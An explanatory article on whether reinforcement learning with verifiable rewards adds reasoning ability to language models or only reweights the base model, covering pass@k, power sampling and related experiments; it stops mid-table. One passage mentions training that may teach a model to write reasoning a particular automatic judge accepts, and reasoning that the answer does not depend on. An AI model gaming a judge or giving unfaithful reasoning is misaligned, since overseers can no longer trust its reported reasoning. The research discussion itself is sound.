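# Why sharpening a base model's distribution can still transform practical capability

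## What it means to say that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming exercise several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs unit tests. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The method became widely known with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. It has since become a standard way to turn a model that continues text into one that works through hard problems.

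Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises scores a great deal, but it is less clear what it adds to the model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models solved far more problems when given one try at each, but the base models caught up and usually solved more when given hundreds. People now often summarise this result by saying that reinforcement learning "only sharpens" a model, and many of them take it as a reason to discount the claims made for such training.

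### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model is a function from a text to a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again, and goes on until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

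P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model can respond differently each time it is asked the same question. If it attempts a geometry problem a thousand times, perhaps thirty responses reach the right answer, most of the others make mistakes at various points, and a few drift off into something unrelated. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In this example, a rollout succeeds with probability p = 3%, and p depends on both the model and the problem.

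Sampling settings also affect which tokens the model produces. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.95 limits each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

The base model is the model as it stands before the reinforcement learning under discussion. Usually that means straight from pretraining, where it learned to predict text and nothing else. RLVR starts from there. A verifier (anything that can tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one) gives each rollout a reward r of 1 or 0, and the training adjusts the parameters to maximise the average reward over a set of problems. In the most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model produces a group of rollouts for each problem, and each rollout gets a score called its advantage:

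advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

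Reweighting a base model means changing the probabilities of outputs it can already produce, without adding new ones. Sharpening is reweighting that concentrates probability on fewer outputs. People have reason to suspect that reinforcement learning only reweights the base model, but the algorithm alone doesn't guarantee this. All problems share one set of parameters, so a success on one problem can change what the model does on another. Each round of training also samples from the model as updated by the previous round. Over thousands of updates, the model could in principle move some distance from the base model, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

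### Counting attempts

The experiments rest on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For one problem with success probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is just p. The measure is very forgiving of rare success. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@256 of 92%. At once in a thousand, it is still 23% at 256 attempts and 64% at 1,024. Trained models gain from repetition as well: *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives that model 79.8% at one attempt and 90.0% at 64 on the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students.

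Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to come from samples. The usual estimator, which Yue and colleagues take over from work on code generation, draws n attempts at each problem with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of all possible batches of k, drawn from the n attempts, that contain at least one success. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, half the batches contain it and the estimate is 0.5. Putting 1/10 into the simple formula would give 0.41, and that shortcut comes out too low on average, which is why people don't use it. When k equals n, the estimator can only return 0 or 1 for each problem. The far right end of a pass@k curve is therefore its noisiest part, and on a benchmark of thirty problems each one is worth 3.3 points.

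A reported pass@k is an average over the problems in a benchmark. This averaging makes possible the famous result in which a trained model leads its base model at small k but falls behind at large k. On a single problem, the model more likely to succeed on each attempt is ahead at every k. But suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from practically 100% to 50%. Whenever a trained model really starts ahead and finishes behind, training must have made success less likely on at least some problems.

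### The experiments of Yue and colleagues

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B, the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the trained versions were public models from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had applied GRPO directly to the base models, using the training sets of two maths benchmarks and rewarding only correct answers. The AIME 2024 comparison also included two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The test problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad and AMC23 to the AIME.

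Both models in each comparison received the same prompt without worked examples, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. Each model generated 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME 2024. Leaving out worked examples kept them from influencing the results, but base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text without them, so some of the gain at pass@1 probably comes from the model learning to lay out an answer properly.

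The curves followed the same pattern in nearly every case. The trained model was ahead at k = 1, but the base model's curve rose more steeply and overtook it at some k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the stronger trained models started with a lead of nearly 30 points but also lost it as k increased.

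The same thing happened in code generation, where a program has to pass its unit tests, and in maths problems that come with pictures. (For those two areas the starting point was an instruction-tuned or distilled model, since training straight from pretraining tends to be unstable there. "Base model" then means whatever the reinforcement learning started from.)

Public models differ in many ways besides the training algorithm, so the group also trained its own. They used six algorithms to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from a competition-maths collection, and kept another 821 for testing. The table shows GRPO's percentage scores over the course of training.

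| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, single-attempt success (pass@1) more than quadrupled, from 9.9 in the untrained model to 42.5 at step 450, while coverage (pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell by about 3 points. The figures people usually quote, a rise from 26.1 to 42.5, cover only steps 150 to 450. On held-out problems, nearly all of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

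Yue and colleagues say that the base model "consistently" takes the lead eventually, which is a little strong for these runs. One of the six algorithms, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at k = 256 on both the training and held-out problems, and all six did so on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Perhaps those curves cross at larger k, since the base model was still catching up. A fair summary is that coverage at a few hundred attempts stays about level or falls somewhat, while pass@1 rises sharply.

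The trained model's outputs vary less than the base model's, which might explain the gap between them. To test this, the group raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. This helped a bit at large k but did not close the gap. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped a bit, but the base model still ended up ahead.

### Where the trained model's answers come from

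Averages can cross even when training adds quite a lot of new ability, so long as the losses outnumber the gains. Yue and colleagues therefore looked at individual problems. They plotted histograms of Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on each Minerva problem before and after training. Afterward, few problems remained at low rates such as 10% or 20%, and many more were near 100%. More problems were also at exactly 0. So the model became reliable on many problems it had solved only occasionally, and stopped solving some others.

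The lists of solved problems fit with this. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On part of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 in common. Only the trained model solved the one remaining problem, which is little evidence of new abilities, though with finite sampling neither list is exact.

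The group then asked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions itself. For this they used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of tokens. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text easy to predict. They took two AIME problems at random, had the base and the trained model write 16 responses to each, added 8 responses by o1, and measured everything with the base model. The trained model's responses landed in the lower part of the range of the base model's own, among the things it tends to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model would very likely produce them.

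This is the weakest part of the case, because two problems are very few and an average over tokens can hide the ones that matter. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens could have 990 with probability 0.99 and ten decisive ones with probability 0.01. Its perplexity would be only about 1.06, yet the base model's chance of drawing those ten tokens would be one in 10²⁰. The test does show that the trained model writes in a style that is probable under the base model, but it can't show that the base model would have made the same decisive choices.

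The contrast with distillation is better evidence. Distillation here means fine-tuning a small model on long worked solutions from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its RLVR-trained version, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve lay well above the base model's at every k. So pass@k at large k can detect an expansion, and the flat result for RLVR isn't due to an insensitive measure. The difference makes sense because distillation trains a model on another model's solutions, whereas RLVR trains it only on its own attempts and a mark for each.

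*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, had already found on GSM8K and MATH that reinforcement learning improved majority voting over K samples but not pass@K. It attributed the improvement to "boosting the correct response from TopK" rather than to better fundamental capabilities. The experiment is only partly comparable to the later ones because it started from an instruction-tuned model and used a learned reward model. The paper also gave its narrow set of questions and plain sampling method as possible reasons for the result.

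The pattern has also held up on newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems with 512 samples per problem. Pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model still led the base model by over 8 points at 64 attempts, but at 256 the lead had vanished, with the trained model at 61.4% and the base model at 61.6%. A model twice the size behaved the same way.

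### Right answers by wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the verifier checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would "solve" about 64% of the problems, and a base model guesses better than chance because it can rule out implausible values. At large k, a pass@k curve on the AIME therefore partly measures guessing, which favors models whose guesses are more varied.

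Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) based their reply on this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. It uses the same estimator as before, but replaces c with the number of fully correct attempts. In one of their examples, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B treats the rhombus as a square, which nothing in the problem allows, and misplaces the point where the diagonals cross, but still gets the correct answer, 480.

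Wen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of solutions to check, too many to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 to judge each chain of thought three times. They report results for requiring one, most or all of the three verdicts to be favourable. Under ordinary pass@K, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its trained version, as in the earlier work. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which were released after the base model's training data ended.

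Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. They looked at the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, those with under 5% of attempts correct. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, leaving 18 of the 30, and the curves still looked much the same. Among the hardest of the remaining problems that each model solved, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6, with one ambiguous case set aside, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

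These findings contradict each other less than it seems. The hand checks show that base models reach some very hard answers through valid reasoning, and that they do so at least as often as trained models on the problems each solves. But these checks cover only a few dozen problems, and the AIME check involved a much smaller model than the 32-billion-parameter pair. The automatic judge covers far more reasoning but is less trustworthy. Wen and colleagues note that part of their data could also mean that training teaches a model to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no error. Late in their training run, the judge typically accepted only about 70% of the reasoning behind correct answers, even on problems the model answered correctly almost every time. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding answers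 alone does not ensure that a reader can verify the reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

Much of the earlier finding still holds after the correction. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the new measure showed little difference between the models, because the base model could solve those problems properly given enough attempts. On Minerva, where the base model had led by 9 points, the measure showed no improvement from training. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training problems, which all had integer answers, and Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers. Whether or not they are right, guessing does not explain the base model's lead on Minerva.

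Research groups disagree about the results on code, which should be a good test because a model rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it was trained from, using up to 1,024 attempts, and found the trained model ahead on most versions of LiveCodeBench. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead, entirely because of the medium and hard problems. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that a later model's gain from reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3% at 8 attempts to 1.2% at 128, while its gain on the newest LiveCodeBench was still 5%. The paper attributes the difference to the small range of possible AIME answers, but the AIME gap would also narrow if both models were approaching the maximum score. In the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested, the base model overtook the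 trained one at large k, as usual. Results at large k seem to depend on the training recipe, and the evidence doesn't support the claim that RLVR never extends coverage.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning gets there by luck with a smaller probability β. Sound rollouts then earn a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage, both in proportion to α − β, so training shifts probability towards sound reasoning even though the reward doesn't assess the reasoning itself. This is a convincing account of why RLVR works, but a defender of the sharpening view could accept the whole proof, because it describes a reweighting of kinds of reasoning that the model already samples.

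### What "already in the base model" can mean

Taken literally, the claim that a solution was already in the base model is empty. The model gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so every finite text has a nonzero probability, including a proof that nobody has found yet. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce the correct reasoning if k, the number of samples, were astronomically large. They answer that the base models succeeded at k = 128 or 1,024, which is few enough samples for a laboratory to draw in practice.

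Whether a base model contains a solution depends on how many attempts are allowed. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts. For a solution with probability one in a thousand, that is about 700 attempts, which a machine can make in an afternoon. At one in a billion, it is about 700 million, so the solution's presence in the model has little practical use. The answer also depends on the sampling settings. With a top-p of 0.95, any text that needs a token from the discarded tail has probability zero, so the same model can contain a solution under one setting and lack it under another. A testable claim would be, for example, that this base model solves this problem within 1,024 attempts, at these settings, according to this verifier.

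*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives the rule that most of this literature uses to interpret pass@k results. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays near or below the base model's, training has mainly reallocated probability. If problems that were unsolved become solvable under the same large budget, the boundary of what the model can solve has moved. The rule is sensible as long as one remembers that the conclusion depends on the size of the budget. Suppose training raises the chance of sampling a correct solution from one in a hundred thousand to one in two. The base model almost certainly fails at k = 1,024, so the change looks like a new ability, but it almost certainly succeeds at k = 1,000,000, where the same change looks like reweighting.

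Part of the disagreement between the two camps is over what it means for a base model to lack an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), for instance, argues that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve lets it assemble complex reasoning that was absent from the base model. Here, as elsewhere in this debate, "absent" has to mean too rare to turn up. Zhang and colleagues, on the other side, note that pass@k with a finite number of samples does not identify every path a model can generate.

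### The deflationary reading

The deflationary reading holds that if training only sharpens a model, its gains are minor, or limited in a way that makes them matter little for real capability. The jump in pass@1 refutes the careless version, which says that RLVR does nothing. The strong version doesn't depend on the perplexity test or on fully settling the question of guessing.

If a base model can solve most of what its trained version solves within a few hundred attempts, then training has shortened the search for answers, using knowledge that came from pretraining. This shortcut is least impressive where RLVR applies, because the method requires a verifier, and anyone with a verifier can run the base model a few hundred times and keep the answers that pass. Training is also limited by the base model. Where the base model never succeeds, there is no reward to learn from, and in the controlled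 runs further training lowered coverage. Better algorithms may extract more, since the base model's pass@256 is still far above any trained model's pass@1, but they would still be drawing on what the base model can already do.

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, it turns occasional successes into dependable ones, and pretraining fixes in advance how much can be gained this way. These gains would eventually run out, so a steep rise in benchmark scores could not be extrapolated indefinitely. People had hoped for something more like AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and kept improving past every human player.

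This argument is serious, and a good part of it may be true. But three claims, all consistent with the crossing curves, count against the conclusion that the gains are minor.

The plainest reason sharpening matters in practice is that someone who asks a model to fix a bug or work out a dose gets one response, usually with no answer key for picking a good one out of 256. Yue and colleagues say they use their measure "not to assess practical utility but to investigate the boundaries of reasoning capacity", so their result isn't a finding about usefulness, even when it is quoted as one.

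Improvements in per-step reliability compound over long tasks, because when every step has to go right, the probabilities multiply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a fifty-step task about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it finishes about three times in five. The first model already got each step right most of the time, so at the level of individual steps the change is purely sharpening. How closely real tasks follow this calculation depends on whether errors are independent and whether the model can notice and repair them.

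The last claim is that reliable success differs in practice from rare success, even when the base model's distribution already contains the solution. A solution that appears once in 300 attempts helps only someone who can run that many attempts and tell which one worked. This is possible when unit tests or contest answers can be used to check the results. It is much less clear that it is possible for a legal brief or a medical plan, or for an agent whose failed attempts have already sent the email or deleted the files.

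## Establish what kind of reweighting took place

People use "sharpening" for two different changes to a language model. Likelihood sharpening makes already probable responses more probable, whether or not they are correct. Reward-directed reweighting makes correct responses more probable, including ones that were rare. Neither adds a response that the base model could not have produced, so both fit the phrase "only sharpens". The two can be hard to tell apart on easy problems, but they can have opposite effects on hard ones.

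The difference matters for the deflationary reading because, if RLVR only sharpened likelihoods, anyone could get its gains by sampling the base model more cleverly, with no training or answer key. If the gains depend on a correctness check, cleverer sampling alone can't reproduce them. Training has then given the model information that its own probabilities did not contain about which of its responses tend to be right.

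### Making likely responses likelier

Likelihood sharpening raises the probability of each complete response to a power α greater than 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. Suppose a base model can give just three responses to a question, the right one with probability 0.5 and two wrong ones with 0.3 and 0.2. At α = 4 the fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, which add up to 0.0722, so the right response rises to 0.87. Now suppose the right response is the one with 0.3. It falls to 0.11, and the model gives the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The arithmetic is identical in the two cases because nothing in it depends on which response is right.

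Many different solutions end in the same answer, and sharpening raises the probability of each solution, rather than each answer, to the power α. Suppose six solutions with probability 0.1 each reach the right answer, and one solution with probability 0.4 reaches a wrong answer. The model is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over many samples would give the right answer. Sharpening with α = 4 would reduce the model's accuracy to about 2%.

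Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give an exact condition for when sharpening helps. Let S be the probability of a correct response at a given α. Then

dS/dα = S × (1 − S) × δ

where δ is the average log-probability (under the base model) of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, with both averages over the sharpened distribution. So a bit more sharpening helps on a question if its correct responses are likelier on average than its wrong ones, and hurts if they are less likely. The sign of δ can also flip along the way. With a right response at 0.3, one wrong response at 0.4 and three more at 0.1 each, success goes from 30% to 32% at α = 2 and then down to 24% at α = 4.

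Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α on 20 questions from MATH-500. Accuracy on one question was highest at α = 16, while accuracy on another was already perfect at α = 2. On average, accuracy at the usual α = 4 was 17 percentage points lower than at each question's best setting. The sample is small, but the formula predicts this spread in the best α.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove a more general version, in which the gain depends on the covariance between correctness and log-probability. As a control, they sharpened a randomly initialised model. The average log-probability of its tokens rose from −13.4 to −12.4, as intended, but its accuracy stayed at zero. Likelihood sharpening improves accuracy only to the extent that pretraining has made probability correlate with correctness.

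Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power α is different from lowering the temperature, which acts on one token at a time, as Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose responses are two tokens long, and AB has probability 0.4 while BA and BB have 0.3 each. At α = 4, likelihood sharpening starts with A 61% of the time, because AB is the likeliest complete response. Sampling at the matching temperature of 1/4 uses only the first-token probabilities, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and starts with A just 16% of the time. Calculating the sharpened probability of each token exactly requires a sum over every possible continuation, which nobody can compute for a long text. All practical methods are therefore approximations, and the approximations affect the results.

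### Making correct responses likelier

For reward-directed reweighting, one also needs a measure of how far a model has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution q and an old distribution π, it is the average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over responses y drawn from q. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, so that a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

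π*(y) = π(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^(1/β) and leaves the weight of every wrong one alone. Z divides both by the same number, so it drops out when one takes the odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

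odds after = odds before × e^(1/β)

With 1/β = 5, the odds of success are multiplied by about 148. A 2% success rate corresponds to odds of 0.0204, which become 3.03, or a success rate of 75%. An occasional success therefore becomes fairly dependable, but a success rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, which is still very rare.

Tomihari and Sato connect the two kinds of sharpening by pointing out that if the reward is the base model's own log-probability, ln π(y), the formula becomes π(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. The usual exponent, α = 4, corresponds to β = 1/3. One equation therefore covers both kinds, and they differ only in whether the reward comes from the model's own probabilities or from an outside check.

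The formula raises the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so pass@k would rise on each of them at every k. It also leaves the proportions among correct responses unchanged, so an unusual solution gains by the same factor as a common one. The falling coverage in Yue and colleagues' curves must therefore come from the ways current training methods depart from the formula, for instance because small groups of rollouts miss rare solutions, or because an update for one problem disturbs another. Better methods might avoid this loss.

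The formula is best read as a description of the direction in which the reward pushes, not a prediction of where training ends up. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used values of β such as 0.01, for which the multiplier is e^100, a number with 44 digits. At the exact optimum, a model would be certain to solve practically every problem it had any chance of solving. Trained models get nowhere near that, because they have to find successes by sampling and store what they learn in shared parameters. Many groups also drop the KL penalty, and then any distribution that puts all its weight on correct responses is equally good, including one that repeats a single solution.

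### How far a model has to move

Conditioning on success is the extreme case, where β goes to zero. It throws out every wrong response and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. If the base model succeeds with probability p, each correct response goes from π(y) to π(y)/p. The ratio q(y)/π(y) is then 1/p for every response that can still occur, and the KL divergence is the average of a constant:

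KL = ln(1/p)

No other distribution that always succeeds is closer to the base model. The table lists this distance in nats (natural-log units) next to the effect of multiplying the odds by e⁵.

| Success rate of the base model | After multiplying the odds by e⁵ | Distance to certain success, ln(1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 0.7 nats |
| 2% | 75% | 3.9 nats |
| 0.1% | 13% | 6.9 nats |
| one in a million | 0.015% | 13.8 nats |

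Going from 2% to certainty takes 3.9 nats for a whole response. A long worked solution can run to 6,500 tokens, which averages out to 0.0006 nats per token, far too little to notice by comparing the two models' probabilities at a typical position. A small measured difference between a trained model and its base model is therefore no reason to expect them to behave in nearly the same way.

The KL divergence of a response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, and a handful of tokens can account for nearly all of it. Suppose a solution depends on four choices, each of which the base model gets right 38% of the time, and the rest is routine. The base model then succeeds in about 2% of attempts. Training the model to always get those four choices right raises its success rate to 100% without changing the thousands of other tokens.

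By this measure, even the one-in-a-million solution is fairly close, at 13.8 nats. The obstacle is finding it, because with eight rollouts per problem, training would produce a success about once in 125,000 visits to that problem. Real training can also shift the distribution further than it needs to, because the reward doesn't penalise irrelevant changes of wording or layout.

### Getting the gains without an answer key

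Karan and Du made the best-known attempt to reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning by likelihood sharpening alone. Their method, power sampling, approximates p_α with a Markov chain Monte Carlo procedure, a standard way to sample from a distribution that one can't sample from directly. The program writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and keeps either the old or the new version. The chance of keeping the new one is

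min(1, [P(new)/P(old)]^α × correction)

where the correction allows for how easily the program would propose each version from the other. The program does this ten times per block and then moves on, generating nearly nine times as many tokens as it would by writing the response once. At no point does it consult a verifier.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO on problems from the same collection. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, power sampling scored 57.3% and the maths-trained model 53.7%. Karan and Du also found that the GRPO model's responses were among those to which the base model assigns the highest probability, as one would expect if RLVR were likelihood sharpening.

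This is good evidence for the deflationary reading, at least on problems of this difficulty, but it needs two corrections. First, sampling at low temperature, which needs no extra compute, already took the base model to 69.0% and so achieved more than three quarters of the gain from power sampling. Comparing against plain sampling therefore makes both power sampling and GRPO look more powerful than they are. Second, the paper's largest margin, about 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is over a weak GRPO model. GRPO had left the MATH-500 score almost unchanged and lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating that model shows very little about reinforcement learning.

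Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers don't actually sample from p_α. In their diagnostics, Karan and Du's procedure behaved increasingly like a hill-climber as α rose, accepting a new version almost only when it was more likely than the old one. Power-SMC, a faster variant that grows a population of responses in parallel, ended with 64 responses that had only six distinct beginnings among them.

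If the samplers merely pick out likely responses, a simpler method should do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N, which draws N responses at low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, plain sampling scored 39.0%, low-temperature sampling 63.1%, best-of-N 67.2% and Power-SMC 70.6%. Best-of-N recovered almost nine tenths of Power-SMC's gain over plain sampling, but only a little over half of its gain over low-temperature sampling. A modified version, which keeps and duplicates the four most likely of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens, reached 70.0%. For that version, the claim that simple selection explains most of the benefit holds up on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same version did worse than Power-SMC with all three models. The accuracy comparison covers only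 Power-SMC, so it doesn't show how much of Karan and Du's result best-of-N would recover.

### What happens when sharpening succeeds

Talwar and colleagues then trained a model to match p_α directly, which gets much closer to the target than sampling does. The training failed with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B because the model's responses became far too short. With the instruction-tuned version, it produced the best scores of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA.

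Sharpening favors short responses because each extra token multiplies the probability of a response by a number no greater than 1. If tokens have probability 0.9 on average, a response of ten tokens has a probability of about one in three, and one of 500 tokens has a probability of about one in 10²³, so a careful derivation is far less probable than a bare guess. The approximate samplers avoid this problem because they don't get close enough to their target distribution, which is part of why power sampling looked good.

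Mittal and colleagues found the same collapse in a direct comparison of the two kinds of sharpening. They ran one reinforcement-learning procedure twice on the same model and changed only the reward, using the starting model's log-probability in one run and the correctness of the final answer in the other. Their hardest tests used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model that had already had a good deal of training after pretraining, on problems from the AIME and from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). These are the percentages of single attempts that succeeded:

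| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Likelihood reward, end of training | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Correctness reward, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 29.0 | 16.6 |
| Correctness reward, end of training | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

Power sampling made the model slightly worse on all three. The likelihood reward helped at first but then severely damaged the model, and Llama-3.2-3B's MATH-500 score fell from 38.2% to 1.9%. The reward kept rising throughout, so the problem was the objective, not the optimiser. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of the responses during training, most of the damage disappeared, and the Llama model finished at 44.5%.

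At the best checkpoint, the early gains from the likelihood reward were sizeable on two of the three tests, and on AIME 2025 they came within half a point of the correctness reward's. But knowing when to stop training means measuring accuracy against an answer key. On easier problems, likelihood sharpening worked without an answer key. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, beam search, which looks for the likeliest response, scored 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for the correctness reward.

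*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* uses "distribution sharpening" to mean only likelihood sharpening, so its title is easy to misunderstand. Its experiments show that a correctness reward has an effect that a likelihood reward doesn't. They don't show that the correctness reward adds responses the starting model couldn't give, because reward-directed reweighting alone would produce the same pattern.

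### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues compared a base model with its trained version and asked which changes to the base model's output during generation would recover the benefit of training. Their main pair was again Qwen3-4B and its GRPO-trained version, and they had removed problems that appeared in the 2022 and 2023 AIME papers from the training set. In this run, with 16 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

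Power sampling did not reproduce the trained model's gains. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.58%, against 10.00% for ordinary sampling and 23.13% for the trained model. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.75%, better than ordinary sampling (9.58%) but about the same as always taking the most likely token (13.33%) and far below the trained model (22.92%). It did not help a model twice the size on either year's problems. Long solutions seem to be part of the reason, since the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition about doubled.

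For this pair of models, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from training, even on MATH-500. This is well below Karan and Du's result, partly because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some sharpening. In Karan and Du's figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovers 87% of the gain relative to plain sampling, but 61% relative to low-temperature sampling. The remaining difference probably comes from the models and how well their training went.

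The central experiment ran both models on the same text and compared their most probable tokens at each position. The program sampled the next token from the base model unless the two top tokens differed, in which case it inserted the trained model's top token and both models continued from there. It inserted a token at about 4% of positions, and pass@1 rose to 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

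Every response the program produced this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, so the group tried making the base model begin with that word, with no other help. They also tried starting with "Alright" and applying the same rule about disagreements, but inserting the base model's own most likely token instead of the trained model's.

| What the base model received | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
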